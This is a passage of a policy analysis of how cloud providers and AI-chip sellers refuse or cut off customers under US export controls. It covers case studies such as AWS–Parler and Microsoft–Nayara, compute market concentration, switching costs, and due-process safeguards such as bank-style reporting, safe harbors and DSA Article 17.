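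A larger weakness in the fair-price argument is that the neocloud's 0.67% threshold depends only on the firm's profit and the penalty it faces. The formula leaves out the harm a violator might do and the losses of lawful customers, so the threshold would be the same for a carmaker as for a weapons laboratory. It could match what the public would choose only by coincidence. The argument also assumes that the refused violator can't get the same chips elsewhere and that the firm had no better option, although a $100,000 investigation would have spared most lawful customers if somebody had paid for it.

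BIS could settle part of the dispute by reviewing a random sample of, say, 200 refusals by providers and sellers. It would examine the evidence the firms had and decide which customers they could have served lawfully. If they could have served 150, the over-compliance rate would be about 75%, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points. BIS would have to promise not to use the files against the firms, which would otherwise have a reason to keep poor records.

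Researchers could also compare Chinese customers with customers from other countries who rent the same amount of computing power. The rule gives providers no direct reason to drop a Chinese company that rents 300 H100s for its own use from a single site. Suppose rentals to such companies fell by 40% after November 19, while rentals of the same size to Japanese and Indian companies fell by 5%. The 35-point difference would be a rough estimate of over-compliance, though some Chinese companies may have left on their own because they expected trouble.

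Nvidia could provide a simpler test by disclosing from its own records how many of the buyers it removed in Asia have reapplied, how long they waited and how many it took back. If it took back many, that would suggest that the first review removed many honest companies, and that reapplying works. If it took back few, Nvidia may have been right to remove the others, or they may have given up.

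## What happened to customers who were cut off

Chip makers and cloud companies rarely publish their refusals, so the best evidence of how they treat refused customers comes from a few disputes that reached a court or the press. Most concerned a social network's website, an oil refiner's email, a prosecutor's mailbox or a military unit's stored phone calls, rather than AI compute rules. They are still useful because the companies involved, Amazon and Microsoft, relied on general terms of service, as they also do when they rent out AI chips. They are less useful for understanding chip sellers, because those companies don't run customer accounts that they could close.

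### Amazon Web Services and Parler

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, signed up with Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2018 and removed as few of its users' posts as it could. On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Three days later, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. on January 10 because Parler had no effective way of dealing with posts that encouraged violence. The site went offline that night, and Parler sued the next morning.

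The facts were largely undisputed, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). AWS submitted examples of posts that broke its acceptable use policy, and Parler did not deny the violations. Parler also acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence, and blamed the backlog on a surge of new users.

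AWS and Parler disagreed about how much warning Parler had received. AWS said it had complained repeatedly for weeks. Parler said it first heard of a serious breach only hours before the cut-off, and pointed to a clause that gave either side 30 days to fix one. But the next clause let AWS end the contract immediately, without waiting 30 days, whenever it had the right to suspend the account, and it had that right if it determined that Parler was in breach.

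Parler asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have made AWS restore the service while the case continued. A customer seeking one normally has to show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer harm money can't repair, and that fairness and the public interest favor it. Judge Barbara Rothstein denied the request on January 21. She accepted that going out of business might be irreparable harm, but Parler had conceded that damages could cover much of its loss. *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reports that by then Parler had only a bare-bones website through a Russian-owned service.

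The Denver drug-design start-up would have a better contract claim than Parler because it denies breaking any rule. It might still fail to get an injunction, because the loss from an interrupted training run can be measured in money and a judge could leave the start-up to seek damages later.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft then suspended the refiner's email, Teams accounts and other services. Profit's *Russia-backed Indian refiner sues Microsoft over suspended services* (2025) reports that Nayara had paid for its licences and that Nayara said Microsoft neither warned nor consulted it.

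The company also lost access to its own data and blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, as WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) reported. It switched to the Indian provider Rediff for basic email, but Rediff could not recover the messages and files that Microsoft held, according to Outlook Business. An AI developer locked out of its saved models would have the same problem, because chips from a new provider would be of little use without those models.

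Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court under India's arbitration law. On Monday, July 28, the court formally notified Microsoft of the case. Microsoft restored the services at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the hearing. Rediff (2025) dates the cut-off to that Monday, so the outage would have lasted about two days.

Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the petition in its favor, but Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara withdrew it. Either way, the court did not rule on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services. It noted that the immediate problem was over, told Microsoft to address any further concerns, and allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred.

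The European sanctions were still in force when Microsoft restored the services, and Microsoft said it was discussing the matter with the European Union. If the sanctions had clearly required the suspension, Microsoft could hardly have ended it two days later. The company seems to have suspended the services as a precaution, then reconsidered when doing so also created a legal risk. The talks with European officials may have helped to reassure it, so the lawsuit may not have been the only reason for the reversal.

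### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). Court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*).

Microsoft has given several accounts. At first it denied blocking the account and said that the ICC had moved Khan's email to Proton, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*. On May 28, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the ICC since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". This statement does not identify who disconnected him. Microsoft added that it had never stopped serving the ICC itself. That may well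 be true, because the ICC was the customer and Khan was one of its users.

Members of the British Parliament raised the case in February 2026. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told them that the ICC, not Microsoft, decided to end Khan's access, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct an "inaccuracy" in this testimony, as Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap* relays from The Register. Khan lost the account, but Microsoft's part in closing it is still unclear.

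The ICC could at least discuss the problem with Microsoft for weeks, but Khan had no contract with Microsoft that he could use to complain. A neocloud's customer is in a similar position when a chip supplier objects to that customer.

### An Israeli military unit's cloud storage

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review nine days later and hired the law firm Covington & Burling. On September 25, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's storage and AI services. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

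The investigators worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, without opening the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the article, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not see under its privacy commitments. A compute provider that suspects a customer of training a forbidden model has the same difficulty, because its billing records can support an accusation but someone else may have to make it.

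The ministry received more procedure than Parler or Nayara did. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that the company discussed the decision with the ministry and let it submit evidence that its use of "the disabled services" complied with the terms. The phrase suggests that the ministry got this chance when the services were suspended or afterward, much like the prompt hearing that the *Mathews* test supported for the Denver start-up. However, Microsoft both made the decision and heard the ministry's response.

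Microsoft also acted more narrowly than AWS had, disabling specified subscriptions while continuing its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity. According to press reports that Microsoft cites, the ministry planned to move the recordings to a competing cloud, so it apparently still had them.

Microsoft has since promised changes in five areas, including closer checks before it signs national security contracts and a way for employees to report concerns anonymously. None of the changes gives a suspended customer a right of appeal.

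### Compute refusals in 2026

The best-documented cut-off so far under the new export restrictions involves Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for chip smuggling. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and several of its units to the Entity List on November 23. The next day, the data center company DayOne began telling its lenders that it was dropping Speedmatrix, its tenant for 18 megawatts of capacity. *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026) reports this, citing Bloomberg, and calls DayOne the second landlord to do so. Eighteen megawatts could power roughly 14,000 H100s, not counting cooling.

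Bloomberg News reported that DayOne cut ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Coglianese, 2026, *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports*).

It is unclear how far the law required DayOne to act. The Entity List restricts the supply of US goods to Speedmatrix, and a landlord mainly supplies floor space, power and cooling. But export law forbids anyone to store or service goods they know were exported unlawfully, and DayOne could not be sure that every chip in the building had been exported lawfully.

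Officials and investors also pressed data center operators to cut off customers. On November 24, Malaysia urged operators to cut links with seven companies newly blacklisted by the US, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. DayOne had to drop Speedmatrix if it wanted investors to reconsider its prospects, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026). Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reported that DayOne had put its plans for a stock market listing on hold.

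DayOne told its banks that it would end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days. If Speedmatrix has the full 90 days, it has far more time than Parler or Nayara had. But Speedmatrix is itself a neocloud, so its renters, some of whom may not have needed a licence, will lose their machines too. They have to rely on Speedmatrix to tell them when to move their data.

In early November, Oracle ended a $7 billion contract with another Chinese customer, the technology company Tencent, weeks after signing it, according to ServerNews' *Oracle отказалась от облачной ИИ-сделки с Tencent, лишившись многомиллиардного контракта* (2026). Tencent had planned to rent 100,000 advanced AI chips in Oracle's data centers in Southeast Asia. The remote access rule took effect two weeks after Oracle withdrew, so it cannot have required the withdrawal, though Oracle may have anticipated the rule.

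More cut-offs may follow before the February 17 deadline for existing operators to get licences.

### The cases side by side

The table leaves out Tencent, which lost a contract for future capacity rather than a service it was already using.

| | Parler | Nayara Energy | ICC prosecutor | Israeli military unit | Speedmatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the cut-off | Nobody outside AWS, as far as the court papers show | No known request | US government, through sanctions | Nobody formally; press reports and employees' concerns prompted a review | Malaysian government; investors also wanted it |
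| Rule | AWS's acceptable use policy | EU sanctions | US sanctions | Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance | US Entity List |
| Evidence | Sample posts, which Parler did not dispute | The EU's listing of Nayara | The sanctions order | Microsoft's business records and press reports | The US listing, over alleged chip diversion |
| Notice | One to two days | None, according to Nayara | Talks with the ICC from February; Khan's own notice is unknown | A public review began six weeks earlier | Up to 90 days |
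| Reasons | Yes, by email | Sanctions, though Nayara says Microsoft did not consult it | Sanctions | Yes, in public | The US listing |
| Appeal to the company | None known | None known | None known | A chance to submit evidence | None known |
| Length and ending | Still cut off when the judge ruled ten days later | About two days; Microsoft restored service before a hearing | No known restoration | No known restoration | DayOne was still ending the contracts in early December |

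### What brought service back

Of the five customers, only Nayara is known to have got its service back from the same company. Nayara and Parler both sued, but their cases differed, mainly in what was disputed. Parler had not denied that posts on its site broke the rules, and its contract allowed immediate suspension, whereas Nayara could argue that Microsoft had misread a law. Two lawsuits are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that suing helps most when the provider cut off service out of caution and can legally restore it.

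Publicity did not help Parler, whose suspension was front-page news, and in the Israeli case publicity led to the cut-off. Governments also did more to cause these cut-offs than to reverse them. American and European sanctions preceded two of them, and American and Malaysian officials acted against Speedmatrix. The Delhi High Court is the only public body known to have helped a customer, and it only needed to notify Microsoft of the case.

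A small company could file the same petition as Nayara but would have less influence. Nayara owns about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global, so trouble with its email could affect the country's fuel supply. Milward told the British committee that a company that willingly cut off its customers "would not have a business for very long". That risk may deter a provider from dropping a refinery or, as the Pentagon dispute showed, a developer as valuable as Anthropic, but losing a customer with 100 chips would hardly affect the provider. Milward also said that Microsoft's contracts include commitments to support its government customers, whom it is willing to defend in US courts, but a start-up is unlikely to get such a promise.

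The cost of a lawsuit matters too. Suppose an emergency application to a court costs $50,000. A company that rents 100 H100s at $2.50 per chip per hour pays $6,000 a day. If the rent is a fair measure of what each lost day costs, the number of days a successful lawsuit must save is:

$50,000 ÷ $6,000 per day ≈ 8.3 days

If the chance of winning is even, the lawsuit must save about 17 days to cover its cost, which is longer than Nayara's whole outage. The Denver start-up pays $120,000 a day for its 2,000 chips, so the same lawsuit would need to save less than half a day to cover its cost.

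Even a customer who can afford lawyers may get no help from a court. If the start-up really had a Chinese parent, no American court would order its provider to ignore the licence requirement. A Japanese court might hold the Osaka neocloud to its contract with a Chinese tenant, but the neocloud would then have to choose between disobeying the court and losing its chip supply.

### Refusals that leave no record

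These cases all became public because the customer was prominent, somebody sued, or a journalist had sources. Most refused customers probably have none of these advantages. A company that never got an account may know only that a salesperson stopped replying. The same may be true of a company that a neocloud turns away because of the chip sellers' ban on Chinese tenants, which Stan reported. A neocloud that loses its own supply also has a reason to keep quiet, because the news could frighten its lenders. AIAIAI.FYI, citing SemiAnalysis, reports $12.58 billion of delayed and cancelled business. That figure must include many such customers, but it doesn't show how suppliers treated them.

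This can badly distort the picture. Suppose providers cut off 1,000 customers, of which 20 are large and 980 small. Half of the large customers' cases become public, but only one in 200 of the small ones'. Now suppose half of the large customers get their service back, compared with 5% of the small ones, and that publicity makes no difference:

| | All cases | Public cases |
|---|---|---|
| Large customers | 20 | 10 |
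| Small customers | 980 | About 5 |
| Share who get service back | 6% | 35% |

About one in 17 customers who are cut off recover their service. The rate is one in three among public cases, so looking only at those would overstate how often customers recover.

On the other hand, small customers may do better than the public cases suggest if providers often suspend accounts by mistake and restore them after one phone call. Nobody has a reason to sue or call a reporter over such a suspension. Providers could check this in their own logs, which should show when they suspended each account and whether they restored it.

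## Whether a refused customer can go elsewhere

A customer that cannot get its account back has to find another supplier. Nayara replaced its basic email within days, but an AI developer needs hundreds or thousands of advanced chips. The argument that private enforcement is decentralized assumes that other companies remain free to accept such a customer after one refuses it.

### Who has the chips

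A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, and their share is growing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate converts each chip into H100 equivalents based on its speed at 8-bit arithmetic, and the underlying data leave out some owners. Not all of that 71% is for rent. Meta has no cloud division, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and the other four use some of their chips for their own models and products.

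Figures for cloud services as a whole show a similar pattern. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* covers the world market. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) covers Britain and the European Economic Area together. Kirkwood's *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (2026) compares American and European providers.

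| Market | Shares | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute owned, worldwide | Five hyperscalers 71% together | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Cloud services, worldwide | Amazon 28%, Microsoft 21%, Google 14% | End of 2025 | Synergy Research Group |
| Rented processing, storage and networking, UK and EEA | Microsoft and AWS 30–40% each, Google 5–10% | 2024 | CMA |
| Cloud services, Europe | Major US providers 65%, European providers 15% | 2024 | Kirkwood |

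The last three rows include ordinary work such as hosting websites. The CMA found that ordinary servers are no substitute for AI chips, and that the few customers who rent AI chips are mostly AI developers. It considered Microsoft, AWS and Google strong in renting out these chips and other providers significantly weaker. CoreWeave, a neocloud, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years. It became one of the ten largest cloud companies, but with only about 1% of the market.

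Nvidia's share of the chips is harder to establish, because Google and Amazon also design their own. Nvidia's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue, according to Epoch AI, and the largest owners of its chips are hyperscalers. Suppose the other half of Nvidia's chips accounts for all the compute that the five hyperscalers don't own. Nvidia's share of the world total would then be:

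29% ÷ 0.5 = 58%

This is very rough, because revenue is an imperfect guide to computing power and some of the 29% runs on chips from Huawei or AMD. Nvidia's share of what a neocloud can buy is probably higher, because Google and Amazon keep most of the chips they design in their own data centers.

A customer's options also depend on its size. Many neoclouds could presumably supply the Denver start-up's 2,000 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both rented nearly all of them. OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. If one of these providers dropped either developer, very few companies could replace the lost capacity quickly.

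### When competitors share a supplier

If a chip maker limits whom its buyers may serve, server makers and neoclouds pass the limit on to renters because each needs its next shipment. To a customer, this can look like a single decision by the whole market, even if the neoclouds haven't agreed on anything and don't know what their competitors are doing.

Let *s* be the chance that a shared condition excludes a customer, *r* the chance that a provider refuses it for reasons of its own, and *n* the number of providers the customer asks:

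chance that all refuse = s + (1 − s) × rⁿ

If each provider independently has a 20% chance of refusing a customer (*r*) and there is no shared condition, the chance that all five refuse is 0.03%, as in the earlier example. If there is also a 10% chance that a shared condition rules the customer out (*s*), the chance of being refused everywhere is 28% with one provider, 13.6% with two and 10.03% with five. It never falls below 10%, however many providers the customer asks. More competition among neoclouds therefore does little to help a customer that their common supplier has ruled out.

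The fear of losing supply may restrain companies that US officials can't easily reach. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) cites an expert who doubted that Chinese public clouds were offering smuggled chips. A cloud that did so openly could lose the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy.

Some providers that look independent share machines. Microsoft rents compute from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, so a customer that leaves a neocloud for Microsoft could end up on the same neocloud's chips.

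The hyperscalers can decide more independently than neoclouds can. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of TPUs, the chips it designs itself. Nvidia can't set conditions on TPUs, and it can hardly afford to cut off the few customers that provide half of its data center revenue. A customer that a neocloud rejected because of Nvidia's policy might therefore still be able to rent from Google. But if the obstacle is a US licence requirement, Google needs the licence too.

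### The British and European inquiries

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The authority recommended that its board consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it write rules for them.

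On March 25, 2026, the CMA's board decided not to open those investigations for now. The law firm Macfarlanes called the decision a surprise in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. AWS and Microsoft had offered voluntary changes, set out in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). The regulator instead investigated Microsoft's business software and proposed strategic market status for it in October.

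The CMA is continuing its work on cloud services, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). In October, it thought further steps could improve customers' choice. On November 19, it asked for evidence about two kinds of tools that cloud developers use, those that control who can access a system and those that run programs on many machines.

The European Union has gone further with its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. The European Commission designated AWS and Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers on December 8, 2026 (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). They must comply within six months or risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. They will have to let users transfer data continuously and switch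 between software services on their clouds. The Commission has not finished a third inquiry, into whether the DMA suits cloud computing. Kirkwood notes that the DMA's drafters had cloud services in mind for few of its articles.

Both regulators have concentrated on customers that want to leave a provider but find it too difficult, whereas a refused customer has to leave. The new European duties may help it take its data with it, but the ones Kirkwood describes don't require AWS or Azure to accept anyone, and the designation does not cover Nvidia.

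### The cost of moving

The CMA's main commercial complaint was about egress fees, which cloud companies charge customers for moving data out. These fees most affect customers that store a lot of data and spend little on anything else. A company training a model usually spends far more on chips than on storage.

Suppose the Denver start-up has 500 terabytes of data and saved models, and its provider charges $0.08 per gigabyte. The fee is $40,000, a third of what the start-up pays for one day's computing. The time may cost more. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes:

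500 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 400,000 seconds ≈ 4.6 days

At $120,000 a day, that delay comes to about $550,000. The start-up could shorten it by copying the most important files first. If its latest saved model takes up one terabyte, copying it would take only about 13 minutes.

AWS and Microsoft have promised to waive egress fees for British customers that switch, for at least 180 days. The waiver would save a company like the start-up $40,000 but would not shorten the delay. It would not help if the provider had locked the files along with the account. The start-up would then have to repeat 40 days of training, which cost $4.8 million the first time.

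The CMA also described technical barriers. Providers' services have different features and interfaces, and a customer's staff may know only one provider's. Moving from one cloud's H100s to another's should be fairly simple, but moving to Google's TPUs means adapting and retesting the training program. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce this work somewhat.

### Compute North and Compute South

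A customer may also need a provider in a particular country. Lehdonvirta and colleagues recorded where three American hyperscalers (AWS, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) offered AI chips in October 2023. They used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to list every cloud region (a cluster of linked data centers that customers can select) and the Nvidia chips offered there. They also interviewed ten experts.

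One study found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, but only 101 regions, in 30 countries, offered AI chips. China had 27 of these, the United States had 22, and the rest of the world had 52. Nine regions offered the H100, then the newest chip. Eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues grouped countries by the chips they had. The "Compute North" was the United States, China and 15 other countries with chips suitable for training advanced models, either the H100 or the older A100. The "Compute South" was another 13 countries that had only the V100, a 2017 chip better suited to running finished models. They called the remaining countries the "Compute Desert".

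The study counted regions rather than chips, and left out neoclouds and Google's TPUs. It is also three years old. Malaysia had only one region with V100s then, but has since attracted large data centers. The map is therefore more useful for seeing how uneven the market was than for finding chips today.

Fourteen of the 30 countries had only one region with AI chips, so at most one of the six companies offered them there. This matters less for training, because a developer in Peru can usually send its data to Virginia without losing much speed. But a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records abroad needs chips in its own country, and a voice assistant responds more slowly when its server is far from the user. If the only local hyperscaler refuses a customer that needs local chips, the customer needs a local neocloud or its own machines.

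Governments without local compute also have less power to help a refused customer. The Delhi High Court could formally notify Microsoft of Nayara's case, but a court in a Compute Desert country would struggle to make a foreign company reconnect a customer to a data center abroad. Lehdonvirta and colleagues expected rich countries to make up for this with diplomacy or publicly owned machines, which poorer countries can rarely afford.

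The November 19 export rule may increase dependence on American providers because it exempts companies with US headquarters from the licence now needed for chip shipments to five countries. Four of those countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand) were in the Compute South in 2023.

### Huawei, owned hardware and European clouds

Customers that want to avoid the American clouds have several alternatives, but most of them still depend on American chips.

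| Alternative | Avoids an American cloud's own policy | Avoids Nvidia's conditions | Avoids US export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| European cloud with Nvidia chips | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia chips that the customer owns | Yes | Only for chips it already has | No |
| Public supercomputer with AMD chips | Yes | Yes | No |
| Huawei chips in China | Yes | Yes | In practice, mostly |

Huawei's chips offer the most independence, but they are hard to get outside China. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's Ascend AI chips to owners in China. Foreign users face a legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could violate US export controls. An Nvidia customer would also have to adapt its software. Huawei is therefore a more realistic option for the Shenzhen carmaker, which can rent the chips in China, than for a Singapore company that a neocloud has mistaken for a Chinese one.

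Buying hardware protects a company from having its account closed. At $30,000 per chip, the Denver start-up's 2,000 H100s would cost $60 million, the same as 500 days of rent. Servers, electricity and staff would be extra. A company that trains for 90 days would have to find other work for the chips afterwards or resell them. Even the largest independent developers have mostly rented, though Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Buying also requires a willing seller, so having the money doesn't help a company that Nvidia's distributors have rejected.

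European governments and companies promote "sovereign" clouds, which are meant to keep data and control under local law. Such a cloud would have helped the International Criminal Court prosecutor, whose problem was with an American email provider. It helps much less when a chip supplier objects to a customer, because the cloud needs that supplier's chips.

A publicly owned supercomputer can avoid Nvidia. LUMI, which is in Finland and owned by a partnership of European governments, has 11,912 AMD chips. But AMD is American too, so US export rules still apply. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that many other public projects relied on the hyperscalers' infrastructure.

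### Suppliers that are also rivals

A hyperscaler may have reasons other than compliance to refuse a customer. The four largest hyperscalers, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, all develop their own AI models. Some also own stakes in developers that rent from them. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, though later deals will have changed these positions. Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it. SpaceX, which owns an AI developer, rents capacity to both Google and Anthropic.

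These arrangements show that rivals often find it more profitable to serve each other, but a provider could profit more by refusing a smaller customer. The Denver start-up's provider would lose $1.2 million in profit by suspending it on day 40. If the delay helped the provider's own drug-design model win a contract worth $5 million in profit, the provider would gain $3.8 million overall, and it would still cite "compliance reasons" in its email to the start-up.

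None of the five cut-offs compared earlier is known to have been motivated by rivalry. Parler claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor, but Judge Rothstein found hardly any evidence for this. A clearer example, though it involved a model rather than chips, came in June 2025, when Anthropic sharply reduced the coding start-up Windsurf's access to its Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

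The CMA found that Microsoft withheld some software products from AWS and Google, and sometimes charged them more for others than it charged its own cloud customers. It concluded that this weakened Microsoft's two main cloud competitors. This is evidence that a hyperscaler will use its control over something rivals need against them, though the rivals here were other hyperscalers.

Competition law offers a refused customer limited help. American courts rarely make a company deal with a rival. The Supreme Court held a ski resort liable in *Aspen Skiing* (1985) for ending a profitable arrangement with a smaller competitor, but in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) it described that case as near the outer limit of liability. The European Court of Justice held in *Bronner* (1998) that a dominant company's refusal is unlawful only if the service is indispensable, the refusal would probably eliminate competition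 from the customer, and the refusal has no objective justification.

The Denver start-up would have trouble under either approach. No cloud company has a monopoly, so the provider's service is probably not indispensable, and the shared director gives the provider a plausible justification for refusing. A dominant chip maker would have a harder time showing that its product is not indispensable. Courts are stricter when competitors agree to refuse a customer, so it would matter whether sellers had agreed on a ban among themselves or each followed the same supplier's condition. If export law requires a licence to serve a customer, no competition authority could order a company to serve that customer without one.

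The remedies are also slow. The European Commission opened its cloud investigations in November 2025, and AWS and Azure have until June 2027 to comply. That period of about 19 months is more than six times as long as the start-up's training run.

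## Whether safeguards can give refused customers due process

Because competition law works too slowly to help most refused customers, a useful safeguard has to limit what a provider or chip seller may do when it refuses a customer. Several designs could do this, and most are already used for bank accounts, social media posts or sanctions lists, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

### A provider that reports and waits

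One way to limit a provider's discretion is to have it report suspicious activity and let a public body decide what to do. Heim and colleagues suggested that a provider might reduce the compute available to a suspicious job "pending further investigation", much as a bank temporarily flags a payment. Nobody is known to have tried this with compute, but British banks have worked under a similar system for more than 20 years.

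A British bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money reports it to the National Crime Agency and asks for consent to go ahead. The agency has seven working days to object. If it says nothing, the bank can make the payment without risking prosecution for money laundering. If it objects, the bank must wait another 31 days while investigators look for grounds to freeze the money, and a court can extend the wait by about six months.

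The deadline determines who bears the consequences when an official doesn't respond. In Britain, the lack of a response favors the customer, whereas under US export licensing it works as a refusal.

British customers get a quick decision but little chance to influence it, because the bank is generally forbidden to tell them about the report. Jayesh Shah, a customer of HSBC, claimed that delays of this kind had cost him more than $300 million. He lost his case in 2012 because the bank's staff had genuinely suspected him.

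The system could be cheap to run for compute. In the earlier example, one check of 10,000 large customers flagged 219. If each report took an official 40 hours:

219 reports × 40 hours ÷ 1,800 hours ≈ 5 officials

The number of reports would grow quickly if providers reported every unusual customer to protect themselves. American banks, which face penalties for failing to report, file millions of suspicious activity reports a year.

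This design would satisfy most people who want governments to decide. Supporters of private enforcement would keep its main advantages, which are the provider's records and its ability to act within minutes. Critics worried about due process would also want the customer to be told about the report and allowed to answer it. BIS would also have to promise not to penalize a provider for serving the customer while the provider waits for a decision. The remote access rule does not include that protection.

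### Clear criteria and a safe harbor

A safe harbor protects a firm from penalties if it has taken specified steps, even if the customer turns out to be a violator. It could change the decision of the neocloud that refused a $200,000 customer with a 2% risk of a violation. A $100,000 investigation would still have left the neocloud with a 0.2% risk of a ruinous penalty, which a safe harbor could remove.

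If a proper investigation protected the neocloud from the penalty, its expected profit would be:

98.2% chance of clearing the customer × $200,000 − $100,000 ≈ $96,000

The neocloud would now investigate and usually accept the customer. Out of 1,000 such customers, it would serve 980 lawful ones it would otherwise have refused and two violators its investigation missed. Whether this is better overall depends on what the two violators would do with the chips.

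BIS has set precise limits on quantities but vague standards for conduct. Its January rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), sets an exact cap on shipments but is less precise about the "rigorous" customer checks it requires. In May, BIS told "bona fide operators" of data centers that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the guidance does not define "bona fide operators." An operator that doesn't know whether it qualifies can hardly rely on this protection.

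BIS's validated end-user program for data centers comes closer to a safe harbor. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State vet an operator in advance, and BIS then names the operator and its sites in the export regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. A seller can check the list instead of guessing. However, the program approves operators rather than their renters, and a small neocloud may struggle to get through a review by four departments.

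BIS could publish a checklist for renters of what to provide, including registry documents for every owner with a stake of at least 25%, a signed statement of where the parent company has its headquarters, and a monthly count of chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS is accepting comments on the remote access rule until January 19, 2027, so companies can still propose such a checklist.

But violators can also use a checklist to work out how to pass. Three funds each own 20% of the Denver start-up, so it would pass a 25% ownership test even if one Shenzhen group controlled all three. The checklist would also have to cover common control, which would bring back some of the judgment it was meant to remove.

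The cloud industry and supporters of private enforcement would probably like this design best. It also addresses part of the critics' complaint, because the government would write the standard in public, but it would not stop a chip seller from adding stricter conditions of its own.

### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a hosting provider to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes a customer's content or suspends the service. The statement must set out the facts, the legal or contractual ground and the ways to challenge the decision, and it must reach the customer no later than the day the restriction starts.

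Article 17 covers cloud companies because the act treats cloud computing as a form of hosting, which means storing information for a customer. It requires them to give reasons only when they act because the customer's information is illegal or breaks their terms. If a cloud company closed a French stadium contractor's account over the face-recognition data stored there, it would owe the contractor reasons. It would probably not owe reasons to a French start-up that lost access to 2,000 chips because the company suspected it had a Chinese parent, since the objection is to the start-up's owners. The article doesn't apply to a chip maker that refuses to sell hardware, because the chip maker isn't hosting anything.

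The right to appeal applies to fewer services. VdA's *Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, lists Articles 16 to 18 as duties of all hosting services, but the articles on internal appeals and outside dispute bodies cover only online platforms, which spread their users' information to the public. A company that rents out storage or chips as infrastructure is not normally a platform.

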